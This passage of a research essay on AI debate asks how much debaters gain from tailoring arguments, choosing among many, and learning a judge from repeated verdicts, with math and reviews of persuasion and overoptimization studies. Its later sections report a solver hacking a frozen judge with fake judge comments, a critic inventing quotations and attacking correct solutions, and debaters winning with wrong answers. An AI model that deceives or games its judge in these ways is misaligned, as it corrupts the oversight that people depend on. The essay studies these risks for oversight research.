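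Combining the published studies would not yet settle how much an argument gains from tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates comparing AI and human persuaders, but only one, from Salvi and colleagues, involved tailoring.

Message length may explain some of the remaining differences. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose which points to make. They found no difference in style between tailored and untailored debates, and they suspect that GPT-4 used the personal facts to decide which issues to raise. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had several turns and could make many different points to everyone. If tailoring helps mostly by selecting points, it should help more in AI debates with strict length limits,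 such as Kenton and colleagues' 150-word limit on critiques. Nobody has tested this by varying only the length.

### What the persuaders did not know

A defender of the limited-means argument can reply that these experiments shared a weakness with trial consulting. Most of the persuaders had only a few demographic facts about each person, and in the experiment by Park and colleagues, such facts were almost useless for predicting individuals' survey answers. A debater that knows so little about its judges will often choose the wrong argument for them, even if the right one would help a great deal.

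In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts noted that their experiment had tested one model with one set of instructions, and that its result might be "a lower bound" on what AI could gain from tailoring. The later experiments with 19 models used more methods and better information, but the newest of those models dated from early 2025. More capable models may be better at working out what will convince a particular person.

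This reply is least convincing for the largest experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models each person's opinion on the exact issue and their reasons for it. This information is much more relevant to the dispute than age or education, and it resembles the answers to the specific questions that made jurors more predictable. If people differed greatly in which arguments moved them, their stated reasons should have revealed some of those differences, and the models should have gained more than half a point.

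However, people's reasons for an opinion may not reveal what would change it. None of these persuaders had a record of how the person had responded to earlier arguments. Petrova reports that Argyle and colleagues tested only brief interactions, and that tailoring might work better over months or years. A debater that had seen a judge accept expert testimony and reject statistics in 50 earlier debates would have direct evidence about which kind of argument to use.

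The questions in AI debate may also leave more room for tailoring than political issues do. Most people have already heard the main arguments about immigration or taxes, and often no fact would settle the matter. A debate about software or medicine has a right answer, and whether a false argument works can depend on what the judge knows. A pharmacist might notice a false claim about a drug's side effects but miss a mistake in the statistics, while a statistician might do the reverse. A dishonest debater could gain a lot by learning which mistakes a judge tends to miss. The same information could help an honest debater decide which of its opponent's errors it needs to explain.

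The experiments therefore make it likely that a short profile of a person does little to help a persuader on political issues. They are much weaker evidence about how much a debater would gain from a long record of one judge's decisions on factual questions.

### Weaknesses that all judges share

Even if the tailoring gain were zero, a debater could still win by exploiting weaknesses that all judges share. Suppose the debater in the table discovers a misleading argument that raises its chance of winning by 15 points with both skeptics and sympathizers. It would win 60 percent of its debates by using that argument on everyone, up from 55 percent with perfect tailoring before. In both halves of the table, the misleading argument would be the best one for every judge, so the tailoring gain would be zero even though the debater had become more successful and more dangerous.

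Liu and colleagues tried out their slanted rhetoric on AI models but did not adapt it to any individual judge, and it still moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. To find the weaknesses that such rhetoric exploits, a debater needs to know what persuades people in general, which it can learn from the verdicts of many judges.

Searching for arguments that persuade everyone may also make a model less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, because telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But the false claims could still mislead a judge who could not check them.

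## Choosing among many arguments with a learned model of the judge

In most experiments on tailoring, the persuader wrote one message and sent it. A debater could instead write hundreds of arguments, score them with a learned judge model (a statistical or AI model trained to predict a judge's verdicts), and use the highest-scoring one. Even a model that predicts poorly can help considerably, because the debater has so many arguments to choose from. A trial consultant would gain much less from an equally accurate model of jurors, since lawyers can remove only a few jurors.

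### How much selection gains

Suppose a debater has a pool of many arguments for the same answer. Let *t* be an argument's true effect, meaning how much more likely the judge is to vote for the debater after hearing it than after hearing an average argument from the pool. Let σ be the standard deviation of these effects. The judge model gives each argument a score *x*, and the scores are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let *r* be the correlation between the scores and the true effects.

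If the true effects rise in a straight line with the scores, arguments with score *x* have an average true effect of *r*σ*x*. The debater's expected gain is then *r*σ times the average score of the arguments it uses. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much a herd will improve when only the best animals reproduce. They call the average score of the chosen animals the selection intensity, *i*:

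expected gain = *i* × *r* × σ

The selection intensity depends on how many options there are and how few of them one keeps. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the highest of 12 scores is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million is 4.86 above it. The same formula works for jurors if σ is the standard deviation of their leanings. A lawyer who removes the quarter of the jury pool with the worst scores raises the average score of the rest by 0.42. This table gives the expected gains when *r* is 0.3:

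| Choice | Selection intensity | Expected gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the worst quarter of a jury pool | 0.42 | 0.13 per juror |
| Using the best of 2 arguments | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Using the best of 12 arguments | 1.63 | 0.49 |
| Using the best of 100 arguments | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| Using the best of 1,000 arguments | 3.24 | 0.97 |
| Using the best of a million arguments | 4.86 | 1.46 |

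A correlation of 0.3 is near the middle of the range in the 1980 experiment with 367 jurors. A model this weak explains only 9 percent of the variance in the arguments' effects and would pick the better of two random arguments about 60 percent of the time. But a debater that used it to choose among a million arguments would gain almost as much as a debater with a perfect model choosing among 12.

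The gain grows slowly with the number of arguments. Going from 12 arguments to a million triples the gain, while doubling the model's correlation with the judge doubles it. A debater might therefore gain more by improving the model than by writing more arguments.

The standard deviations for jurors and for arguments also measure different things, so the rows of the table are not directly comparable. Suppose jurors' chances of favoring the defense have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, while the effects of the arguments available to a debater have a standard deviation of only 2 points. Removing the worst quarter of the jury pool would then raise the average juror's chance of favoring the defense by about 3.2 points, while choosing the best of a million arguments would raise the judge's chance of voting for the debater by about 2.9 points. The debater gains little from its higher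 selection intensity if all the arguments work about equally well.

The formula also compares the chosen argument with an average one, while the tailoring gain compares it with the single argument that works best across all judges. Much of what a debater gained from selection might therefore come from finding arguments that work on everyone.

### When the formula overstates the gain

The gains from very large pools depend on the bell curve having no upper limit. If the scores were spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, choosing the best of 12 arguments would still gain 0.44 standard deviations, but choosing the best of a million only 0.52. Verdicts have an upper limit too, because a judge who already votes for a debater 95 percent of the time can become at most 5 percentage points more favorable.

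The arguments also have to differ in more than wording. A language model that writes a million arguments may produce only a few dozen ideas. Suppose 12 arguments express three ideas, each worded four ways, and the wording doesn't affect the judge. The debater is then choosing among three options, and its expected gain falls from 0.49 to 0.25 standard deviations.

The most serious problem is that a model's correlation with the truth may not hold among the arguments it rates highest. An argument can score high because it is good or because the model overrates it, and a debater that selects only the highest scores gets more of both kinds. Suppose the model's prediction is the true effect plus a random error, and the prediction has a correlation of 0.3 with the true effect. When the debater picks the best of 12 arguments, the model predicts a gain of 5.4 standard deviations, but the real gain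 is 0.49, or 9 percent of the predicted gain.

Random errors of this kind shrink the gain without reversing it, so choosing among more arguments still helps. Rare but large errors can make it harmful. Suppose one argument in 1,000 cites an impressive source that the judge knows to be unreliable. The model rates these arguments above all others, but they actually do one standard deviation worse than average. The model's correlation with the true effects of all the other arguments is still 0.3. The expected gains are then:

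| Number of arguments | Expected gain from the formula | Expected gain with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | −0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | −1.00 |

If one argument in 1,000 is flawed, a debater with 12 arguments will rarely have a flawed one. With 1,000 arguments, it has a 63 percent chance of having at least one, and the model will then choose it. Testing the model beforehand might not reveal the problem, because a random sample of 100 arguments has a 90 percent chance of containing no flawed ones.

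### Research on overoptimization

AI researchers call this problem overoptimization. They have mostly studied it in reward models, which predict how people would rate an AI system's responses and are built much as a learned judge model would be. In the best-known experiments, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimized responses against reward models of several sizes. They then scored the same responses with a separate reference model that stood in for people's real preferences. The gap between the two scores measured how far the responses were exploiting quirks of the first model.

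Gao and colleagues used two optimization methods. Reinforcement learning trains a system to produce responses that score well, while best-of-N sampling, used in the examples above, generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, with both methods, optimizing too much against an imperfect reward model could eventually lower the reference score.

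*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes this to the reward model's training data. When N is small, the model rates responses well because they resemble those it was trained on. When N is very large, the highest-scoring responses tend to be unusual, and the model was trained on too few like them to rate them well. A debater would have the same difficulty if it learned to model its judge from ordinary debates and then searched for unusual arguments.

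*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as selection becomes stricter, the true reward may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes improvement followed by decline as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, which is too strong as a general rule.

The outcome depends on which responses the model gets wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that overrates every response by the same amount. All its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the responses correctly, so stricter selection does no harm. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that no model does better at best-of-N sampling than one that ranks every response correctly.

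The harmful errors are those that make a model score highly output that is easy to produce but useless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an automated search for better prompts in which one change raised a score for the quality of the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The system had learned to imitate the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

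A careful debater could reduce these losses. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes pessimism, which for a debater would mean marking down arguments unlike any the judge has seen. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* recommends estimating the model's uncertainty, often by training several models and comparing their scores. If one model scores an argument highly and four others give it middling scores, the high score is probably a mistake. But several models trained on the same verdicts may share an error, as the jury consultants apparently did, in which case their agreement would be misleading.

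### An experiment with a dozen replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this kind of selection on people. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a conversation would change someone's opinion. They also trained it to predict other things, such as the person's next reply and whether they would give a message a thumbs up, which helped prevent overfitting. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the trained model sent the person the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

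Selection made two open models, the small Llama 3.1 8B and the large Llama 3.1 405B, almost a third more persuasive. Without it, their conversations moved opinions by an average of 7.3 points out of 100, and selection added 2.32 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the small model's effect rose from about 6 to about 9 points, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily have been chance.

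The gain was much smaller for frontier models, the most capable commercial models of the time. Selection added an average of 0.63 points to a starting effect of 9.8. It made no measurable difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the frontier models' replies may have been too similar for selection to help much, which would mean a small σ in the formula. If we roughly treat each conversation as a single choice, the product of *r* and σ would be about 1.4 points for the open models and 0.4 points for the frontier models in the third experiment. The lower product could mean that the frontier models' replies differed less in their effects or that the trained model was worse at telling which were better, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

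They also think their method probably understates what selection could achieve. The experimenters had told the persuading model which strategy to use in each conversation, such as telling stories or presenting facts, so all the candidate replies followed that strategy. A debater that could also choose between strategies would have more varied options.

Another of their analyses gives some idea of how much more it could gain. They trained a random forest to predict opinion change from the persuading model, its training, its strategy and whether it had personal information. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predicted opinion change, where each prediction was made from data that did not include that conversation. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. But much of the difference may come from choosing a better persuading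 model, which a debater usually cannot do.

Selection for persuasiveness also led the open models to make about one more checkable claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the 500 conversations chosen by the random forest, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

The replies that the trained model chose still worked better on real people, so overoptimization had not canceled the gain. But choosing among 12 or 20 replies is mild selection. Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary the number of replies within an experiment, so we cannot tell whether the gain would have kept growing with 100 or 1,000.

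### Using the judge as its own model

A debater facing an AI judge could try out its arguments on a copy of the judge, so it may not need a learned model. If the judge always gives the same argument the same score, the correlation between predicted and actual scores is 1, and choosing the best of 12 arguments gains 1.63 standard deviations instead of 0.49. Overoptimization in the sense above also disappears, because the debater is choosing by the judge's own scores.

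However, the judge can still be wrong about the answer. In the experiments on reward models, the danger was that a response would score well on the model but fail to please people. A debater with a similarly flawed model of the judge would choose arguments that don't persuade the judge, and would lose the debate. If the debater instead selects arguments with the judge's own scores, it wins more debates, and the danger is that it wins them with wrong answers. The debater therefore benefits from the judge's errors, but errors in its own model of the judge limit that benefit to some extent.

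*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme example of rewarding a model with a score that did not track correctness. A language model trained to answer legal questions earned higher rewards as training went on, but the rewards' correlation with correctness stayed near zero and was often slightly negative. On 320 test questions, the model lost 141 correct answers and gained only 4. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

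Gould, Martin and colleagues of Arcadia Alignment (2026) studied selection in debates directly, in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*. One debater, the proposer, answered a question, and another, the critic, tried to find fault with the answer. In some versions, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters, and the main judge was a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B. The questions were programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, all with checkable answers.

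For each question, they generated 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That is more than 52,000 pieces of text per question, at a cost of about $500. The judge gave each exchange a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the proposer was to be right. From one such collection, Gould and colleagues could calculate what would happen with weaker or stronger selection. If a debater draws *n* answers at random from a pool of *N*, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score, then:

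chance of using the answer ranked *k*th from the bottom = (*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

In a pool of 50 answers, the top-ranked one has a 2 percent chance of being used without selection, 18 percent with best-of-10 and 33 percent with best-of-20. The same formula optimizes the critic, but with the critiques ranked in reverse, because the critic is meant to lower the proposer's score.

This amount of selection typically raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points. Without a critic, accuracy also rose by about 20 points on the visual puzzles. On the programming problems, accuracy fell while the win rate rose, so the proposer was winning more often with wrong answers. Adding a critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy on both the programming problems and the proofs.

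Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than one at random, made the proposer's answers almost no more accurate. This result measures accuracy, not how much a critic gains by choosing its arguments carefully. The selection helped the critic with the judge by design, because it picked the critiques that most lowered the proposer's score. If those critiques lowered the scores of all the answers by a similar amount, the same answer would still score highest, and accuracy would not change.

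Gould and colleagues consider the result on critics inconclusive. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier with stricter selection of critiques. But optimizing the critic made a significant difference on some individual questions. It might matter more on harder questions, or after much stronger selection had made the proposer able to fool an ordinary critic.

### Correcting the model with each verdict

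In the simplest kind of selection, the debater builds a model of the judge, uses the argument with the highest score, and never finds out whether the model was right. A debater that sees the verdicts can use an adaptive search, trying some arguments and using the results to correct the model before choosing again. In the example of the unreliable source, a one-time choice among a million arguments is almost certain to pick a flawed one. An adaptive debater would make the same mistake at first, but it could learn to avoid that source after losing a few times.

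Testing even a few arguments on the judge can help a debater more than having a far larger pool to choose from. Suppose a debater has a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the arguments' true effects, and uses it to narrow 1,000 arguments down to ten. The true effects of those ten average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the debater could then measure each one's effect exactly, the best would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The model's top choice among a million arguments, without testing, would be only 1.46 standard deviations above it.

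With a human judge, such measurements would take many debates, because a single win or loss gives little information about a small effect. If the arguments' effects have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the debater would need about 100 verdicts on each argument just to make the typical measurement error as small as the typical difference between arguments. The gain would then be about 1.8 standard deviations, after 1,000 debates. No human would judge the same debate 100 times as though it were new, so the debater would have to learn which kinds of argument work and apply that to new questions. An AI judge could score the same exchange as often as the debater liked.

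*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports a search in which debating strategies competed in tournaments, were ranked based on the judge's preferences, and evolved over 15 generations. In the first five generations, the average strategy gained about 100 to 150 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. A debater with that advantage over its opponent wins 64 to 70 percent of their debates. Progress then slowed because the search had already eliminated the worst strategies.

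As the debaters became more persuasive, the judge became more accurate on new questions. So strict selection doesn't have to favor falsehood, at least when both sides improve and the better arguments tend to support the truth. The paper calls this relatively weak evidence that debate between ideal players would reveal the truth.

Adaptive search does not remove overoptimization entirely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* summarizes a finding by Gao and colleagues that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but the benefit shrinks with each round. Feedback from a judge also corrects only the debater's mistakes about that judge. If the judge consistently falls for a misleading argument, the debater will learn to use that argument more.

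### What the consultants' record can bound

Mock trials are a small adaptive search in which lawyers try out a case on paid participants and then revise it. The formula suggests why this might help only slightly. Suppose a consultant tests three versions of an argument, each on 30 mock jurors, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 30 votes per version, the measured effects have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the true effects, and picking the best of three gives a selection intensity of only 0.85. The expected gain is about 2 points in a juror's chance of siding with the client.

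If the client's chance of winning rose by the same 2 points, researchers would need nearly 10,000 trials with a consultant and as many without to detect the change reliably. A debater facing a judge who responded to arguments in the same way could gain about 4.9 points, more than twice as much, by choosing among 1,000 arguments. It could do so even if it predicted the arguments' effects less accurately than the consultant, with a correlation of only 0.3 between predicted and actual effects. The debater could gain more because it could consider more arguments, so the consultant's small gain would not limit the debater's.

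Research on jury selection tells us about only one part of the formula, the correlation, and even there it covers jurors' leanings rather than their responses to arguments. A debater with only a short questionnaire about its judge might well have a correlation as low as the consultants', or lower. But the consultants' record doesn't show how many different arguments a debater could generate, how much those arguments differ in their effect on one judge, or whether the debater's model would still be accurate for the most unusual ones.

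The best evidence that debaters would gain little comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' frontier models, whose replies were already persuasive and may have been about equally so. If arguments in AI debate vary as little in persuasiveness, choosing among a million of them will not help much, however predictable the judge is.

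## Facing the same judge many times

A trial consultant meets a juror once and has never seen that juror decide a case, while an AI debater in training may face one judge thousands of times and see every verdict. This counts against premise 4 of the ceiling argument, which says that AI debaters face the same kind of judge as trial consultants do. How much the extra verdicts help depends on what the debater is trying to learn. It can learn which way a judge leans from a few dozen verdicts, but it may need hundreds or thousands to learn which arguments persuade that judge.

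### How fast a debater can learn a judge's leaning

Suppose a debater argues many different questions before many judges. Some judges vote for it more often than others, and the standard deviation of its true win rates with them is τ. After *n* verdicts from one judge, the debater knows what share of those debates it won. Chance makes that share differ from the true win rate, and the variance of this error is *v*/*n*, where *v* is the variance of a single verdict. For a judge who votes for the debater about half the time, *v* is about 0.25. The reliability of the debater's estimate is the share of the variation in its records that comes from real differences between judges:

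reliability = τ² / (τ² + *v*/*n*) = *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* = *v*/τ²

If the standard deviation of the win rates is 10 percentage points, *k* is 0.25/0.01, or about 25. If it is 5 points, *k* is about 100.

| Verdicts seen | Reliability if judges differ by 10 points | Reliability if judges differ by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a consultant with a new juror) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
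| 225 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The debater can also use the reliability to decide how much weight to give a judge's record. Suppose a debater wins half its debates overall but has won 17 of 25 (68 percent) before one judge. With a reliability of 0.5, only half of the 18-point difference is likely to be real, so the best estimate of its win rate with this judge is 59 percent.

A debater learns very little from one verdict here, although people who judge the same case twice are often fairly consistent. The debates are about different questions, and a judge's reaction to one question may be of little help in predicting their reaction to the next. If the debater instead had to predict a second verdict on the same question, and the reliability of a single verdict were 0.5, *k* would be only 1.

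Knowing a judge's leaning is also less useful than knowing how the judge responds to different arguments. A debater can use the leaning mainly to decide which debates deserve the most effort, but to gain from tailoring its arguments, it also has to learn those responses.

### Learning which arguments suit a judge

Sometimes a judge's leaning reveals which arguments the judge prefers. In the earlier example of skeptics and sympathizers, an expert's opinion persuaded 36 percent of skeptics and 68 percent of sympathizers. A debater could use that argument in nine debates with a new judge and guess that the judge was a sympathizer if it won at least five. It would be right about 84 percent of the time. If it then used the argument preferred by the type it had guessed, it would gain about 1.7 points, out of a possible 3, over using the expert for everyone.

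Learning a judge's preference takes much longer if it is unrelated to the judge's leaning. Suppose every judge votes for the debater half the time on average, but half the judges respond better to statistics and half to examples. The preferred kind of argument wins 54 percent of the time and the other kind 46 percent. To identify a judge's preference 84 percent of the time, the debater needs about 78 verdicts on each kind of argument, or about 155 in all.

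The debater needs many more verdicts if the judge's preferences are weaker or there are more kinds of argument. Halving the difference to 4 points quadruples the verdicts needed to about 620. With ten kinds of argument instead of two, the debater would need more than 3,000 to measure each kind equally well. An AI judge could supply that many quickly, but few people would judge 3,000 debates.

A debater could shorten the process by studying other judges first. If most judges belonged to a few types, a handful of verdicts might be enough to recognize a new judge's type. Written reasons would also help, because they give more information about the judge than the verdict alone.

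### Judges with long records

Unlike jurors, court judges have long records, which researchers have used to predict their decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court is a hard test for such predictions because it tends to take difficult cases. It also usually takes a case to correct a lower court's mistake, so a forecast should beat the simple rule of always guessing "reverse". According to *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017), that rule would have correctly predicted about 57 percent of justices' votes and 63 percent of case outcomes over 35 terms.

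*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) reports a model that correctly predicted 71.9 percent of justices' votes from 1816 to 2015. Always guessing "not reverse" would have been right about 62 percent of the time. Judging by the model's error rates, it explained roughly 12 percent of the variance in votes to reverse. The three jury consultants explained 14 percent in the wrongful-termination case, working only from questionnaires. The comparison is loose because the cases were so different, but it shows that long records do not guarantee accurate forecasts.

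Another project fitted a separate model to each justice using data from oral arguments. The models predicted 73 percent of votes correctly from the 1998 term through the 2015 term, compared with about 60 percent for always guessing reversal, according to *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023). Accuracy ranged from 52 percent for Justice Sotomayor to 87 percent for Justice Rehnquist. Both sat for only part of the period, so a longer record probably doesn't explain the difference. A debater might similarly find some judges easy to predict and others almost impossible.

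*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a justice's past opinions reveal how that justice reasons. Language models read the opinions and rated them on 14 questions, such as whether the justice follows the text of a law or its purpose. The researchers averaged the ratings into a profile. They then gave a model the profile and the facts of a new case, but not the justice's name, and had it predict how the justice would answer the main legal question.

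The test used 110 cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Without a profile, a model had to give the same answer for both authors, so it was right exactly half the time. Profiles raised accuracy to 61.7 percent on average across ten models and to 71.2 percent for the best one. Political outlook explains only part of the gain, since profiles still raised accuracy by about 10 points when Zheng and colleagues left out the question closest to political ideology.

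The models' training data covered the real cases, which complicates these results. Without a profile, they gave the majority's answer 91 percent of the time, probably because they reproduced the Court's actual rulings. Even with a profile, they predicted dissenters correctly only 41 percent of the time. The training data may therefore have hidden some of the profiles' value. On the other hand, a model might have identified a justice from the profile and used other information about that person from its training.

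A little history provided most of the gain. Profiles that used only the most recent sign of each tendency raised accuracy by 8.8 points, while profiles that averaged over all the justice's earlier opinions raised it by 11.7. Justices explain their reasoning at length in an opinion, so one opinion can be as informative as many verdicts without reasons.

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, found stronger results in French appeals over where children should live after their parents separate, an area where the law gives judges wide discretion. Zambrano trained a separate model on the rulings of each of 13 presiding judges, who had made between 308 and 824 rulings each, and a general model on almost 12,000 rulings by other judges. The judge-specific models achieved F1 scores of up to 92.85 percent, compared with 82.63 percent for the general model. The F1 score combines precision and recall,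 and a perfect score is 100 percent. Models trained on one judge did not predict other judges' rulings well.

The 10-point advantage probably overstates what a judge's history adds. It is the gap between the best of 13 models and the general one, and some of the 13 had test sets of only about 60 rulings. Each child also counted as a separate ruling, although courts often send siblings to live with the same parent. If siblings ended up in both the training and test data, the models could have scored well by memorizing the family's outcome.

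Since March 2019, French law has banned reusing judges' names to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional behavior. Zambrano notes that violations can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. To avoid linking names to outcomes, Zambrano replaced each name with an ordinary French word.

Companies that often take disputes to arbitration can also meet the same decision-makers repeatedly. But they commonly have a say in who decides, so a high success rate could come from choosing favorable arbitrators rather than arguing better. AI debaters can't choose their judges, so they could gain only by arguing better. The court studies are limited because they measure how well a model predicts decisions, not whether a lawyer could use the predictions to change them.

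### Predicting persuasion from a person's history

*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what a debater would need. (This is not the team that interviewed 1,052 adults.) The study used posts from the same Reddit community as the University of Zurich experiment. A language model predicted whether a particular reply would change a person's mind, with or without information from the person's earlier posts and comments, which averaged 784 per person.

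The researchers trained one model to search this history for useful items and another to summarize them in a short profile. For a post on health care, for example, the first model might search for signs that the person values individual choice over collective benefit. With these profiles, the F1 score of the largest open model they tested rose from 33 to 47 percent. The same model scored only 38 percent when the profiles instead listed demographic traits, such as age, found in the same items.

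The improvement looks much smaller when measured by how well the model ranks replies. A debater would care more about this ranking than about the F1 score, which can rise just because the model changes how often it predicts success. The model gave a successful reply a higher score than an unsuccessful one 65.4 percent of the time without a profile and 68.3 percent of the time with one. If the scores follow bell curves, the correlation between scores and success grew by about a fifth, and by the selection formula, a debater's gain from choosing among many replies would grow by the same proportion. For GPT-4o mini, the profiles raised the F1 score slightly but made the ranking slightly worse.

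It is also unclear how much the profiles captured about the person. Park and colleagues scored each item in a person's history by how much it helped a model's predictions, and the scores from different models were almost uncorrelated. An item that clearly showed what persuades someone would probably help different models. The scores may have been mostly noise, or each model may have needed different information.

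These results support both sides of the argument. Personal histories helped more than demographic traits, as the limited-means argument predicts, but hundreds of Reddit posts and comments improved the ranking by only 3 points. A debater would have more direct evidence, because its records would show which arguments a judge had accepted and rejected, while most Reddit posts and comments aren't replies to someone trying to change the writer's mind.

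### How AI judges respond to different advocates

A debater can question an AI judge as often as its developers allow, and the judge keeps no memory of earlier questions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much AI judges respond to the quality of legal arguments. The study used 15 cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which appeal judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides, and 20 AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, decided about 24,000 contests between the arguments.

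The stronger advocate in each pairing won an average of 58 to 71 percent of contests, depending on the judge, and between 63 and more than 90 percent in the pairing with the widest gap. Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so each would have won about half the time if the judge had ignored the arguments.

The averages slightly exaggerate the effect because Suttle and Lillis counted whichever advocate won more often in each pairing as the stronger one. With about 100 contests per pairing, that advocate would have won about 54 percent of them by chance alone. The results for the least persuadable judges were therefore not far above chance, while the most persuadable judges clearly favored some advocates.

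A judge that seems hard to persuade may just be erratic. The smallest version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was among the least persuadable. But when the experimenters reversed the order of the two sides, it changed its verdict 58 percent of the time, slightly more than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. It also changed its answer 82 percent of the time after hearing only an argument for the other side. A debater could do little to model such a judge when it hears both sides. The more capable judges were steadier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, changed only 11 percent of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

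The advocates did not adapt to their judges, so the experiment did not measure how much they could gain by doing so. The results do suggest that the judges differed in ways an advocate could adapt to. The advocate that made more separate arguments won only 43 percent of the time when the judge was one version of Gemini 3 Pro, but 59 percent of the time when it was one version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

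If the number of arguments caused these differences, an advocate that made fewer arguments to Gemini and more to Qwen would win about 58 percent of its contests against an advocate that did the opposite. An advocate that made more arguments to both would win about 51 percent, so tailoring would gain about 7 percentage points. This estimate is probably too high, because these were two of the most different judges out of 20. The number of arguments may also have been a side effect of which advocate wrote them or how strong its position was. But a debater with thousands of verdicts could easily find a difference of this size.

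The cases had no agreed right answer, so the advocates' success does not show how often they misled the judges. Researchers need questions with known answers to measure that.

### Training against one judge that never changes

Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems for this reason. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the solver and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to hack the judge.

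The solver's most common trick was to add comments to its solutions, written as if they came from the judge or the opposing critic. About 90 percent of its solutions did this by 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. The solver also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial.

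An opposing critic largely prevented this. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one, compared with 77.3 percent when the solver trained on the correct answers. The solver with a critic then stayed near its peak, while the solver without one got worse. That decline matters more than the difference in peak accuracy, because developers would be using a judge for lack of known answers and so would not know when to stop training.

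This protection depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Kenton and colleagues write that accuracy collapsed in early experiments without limits. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. Even with a limit, it used bold text and capital letters and claimed that the solver had made a catastrophic mistake. Instructions to be honest did not prevent this. One version was told to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because attacks earned more reward.

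The weaknesses that the solver learned to exploit seem to carry over easily to new questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver on only a fifth of the problems, its performance on new problems suffered much more if it trained on correct answers than if it trained on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, a debater would not need a separate record of the judge's verdicts on every subject. But Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand the difference, and all the questions were about mathematics.

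The judge was easier to hack when the experimenters stopped it from reasoning at length. The critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge tended to believe it. Allowing the solver to reply brought this weaker judge's accuracy at choosing winners over time, relative to where each judge started, to about the level of the normal judge's without a reply.

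Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by another team, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking grew worse. They note that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training. This may help explain the result, because debaters with little left to learn about mathematics can still learn about the judge.

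Access to thousands of verdicts helped the debaters find some of the judge's weaknesses but did not give them control over it. In a separate experiment, the critic was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, whether or not the solver was right. It improved only slowly, although another version of the critic learned to tell right from wrong solutions. Kenton and colleagues think the judge may have been too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy.

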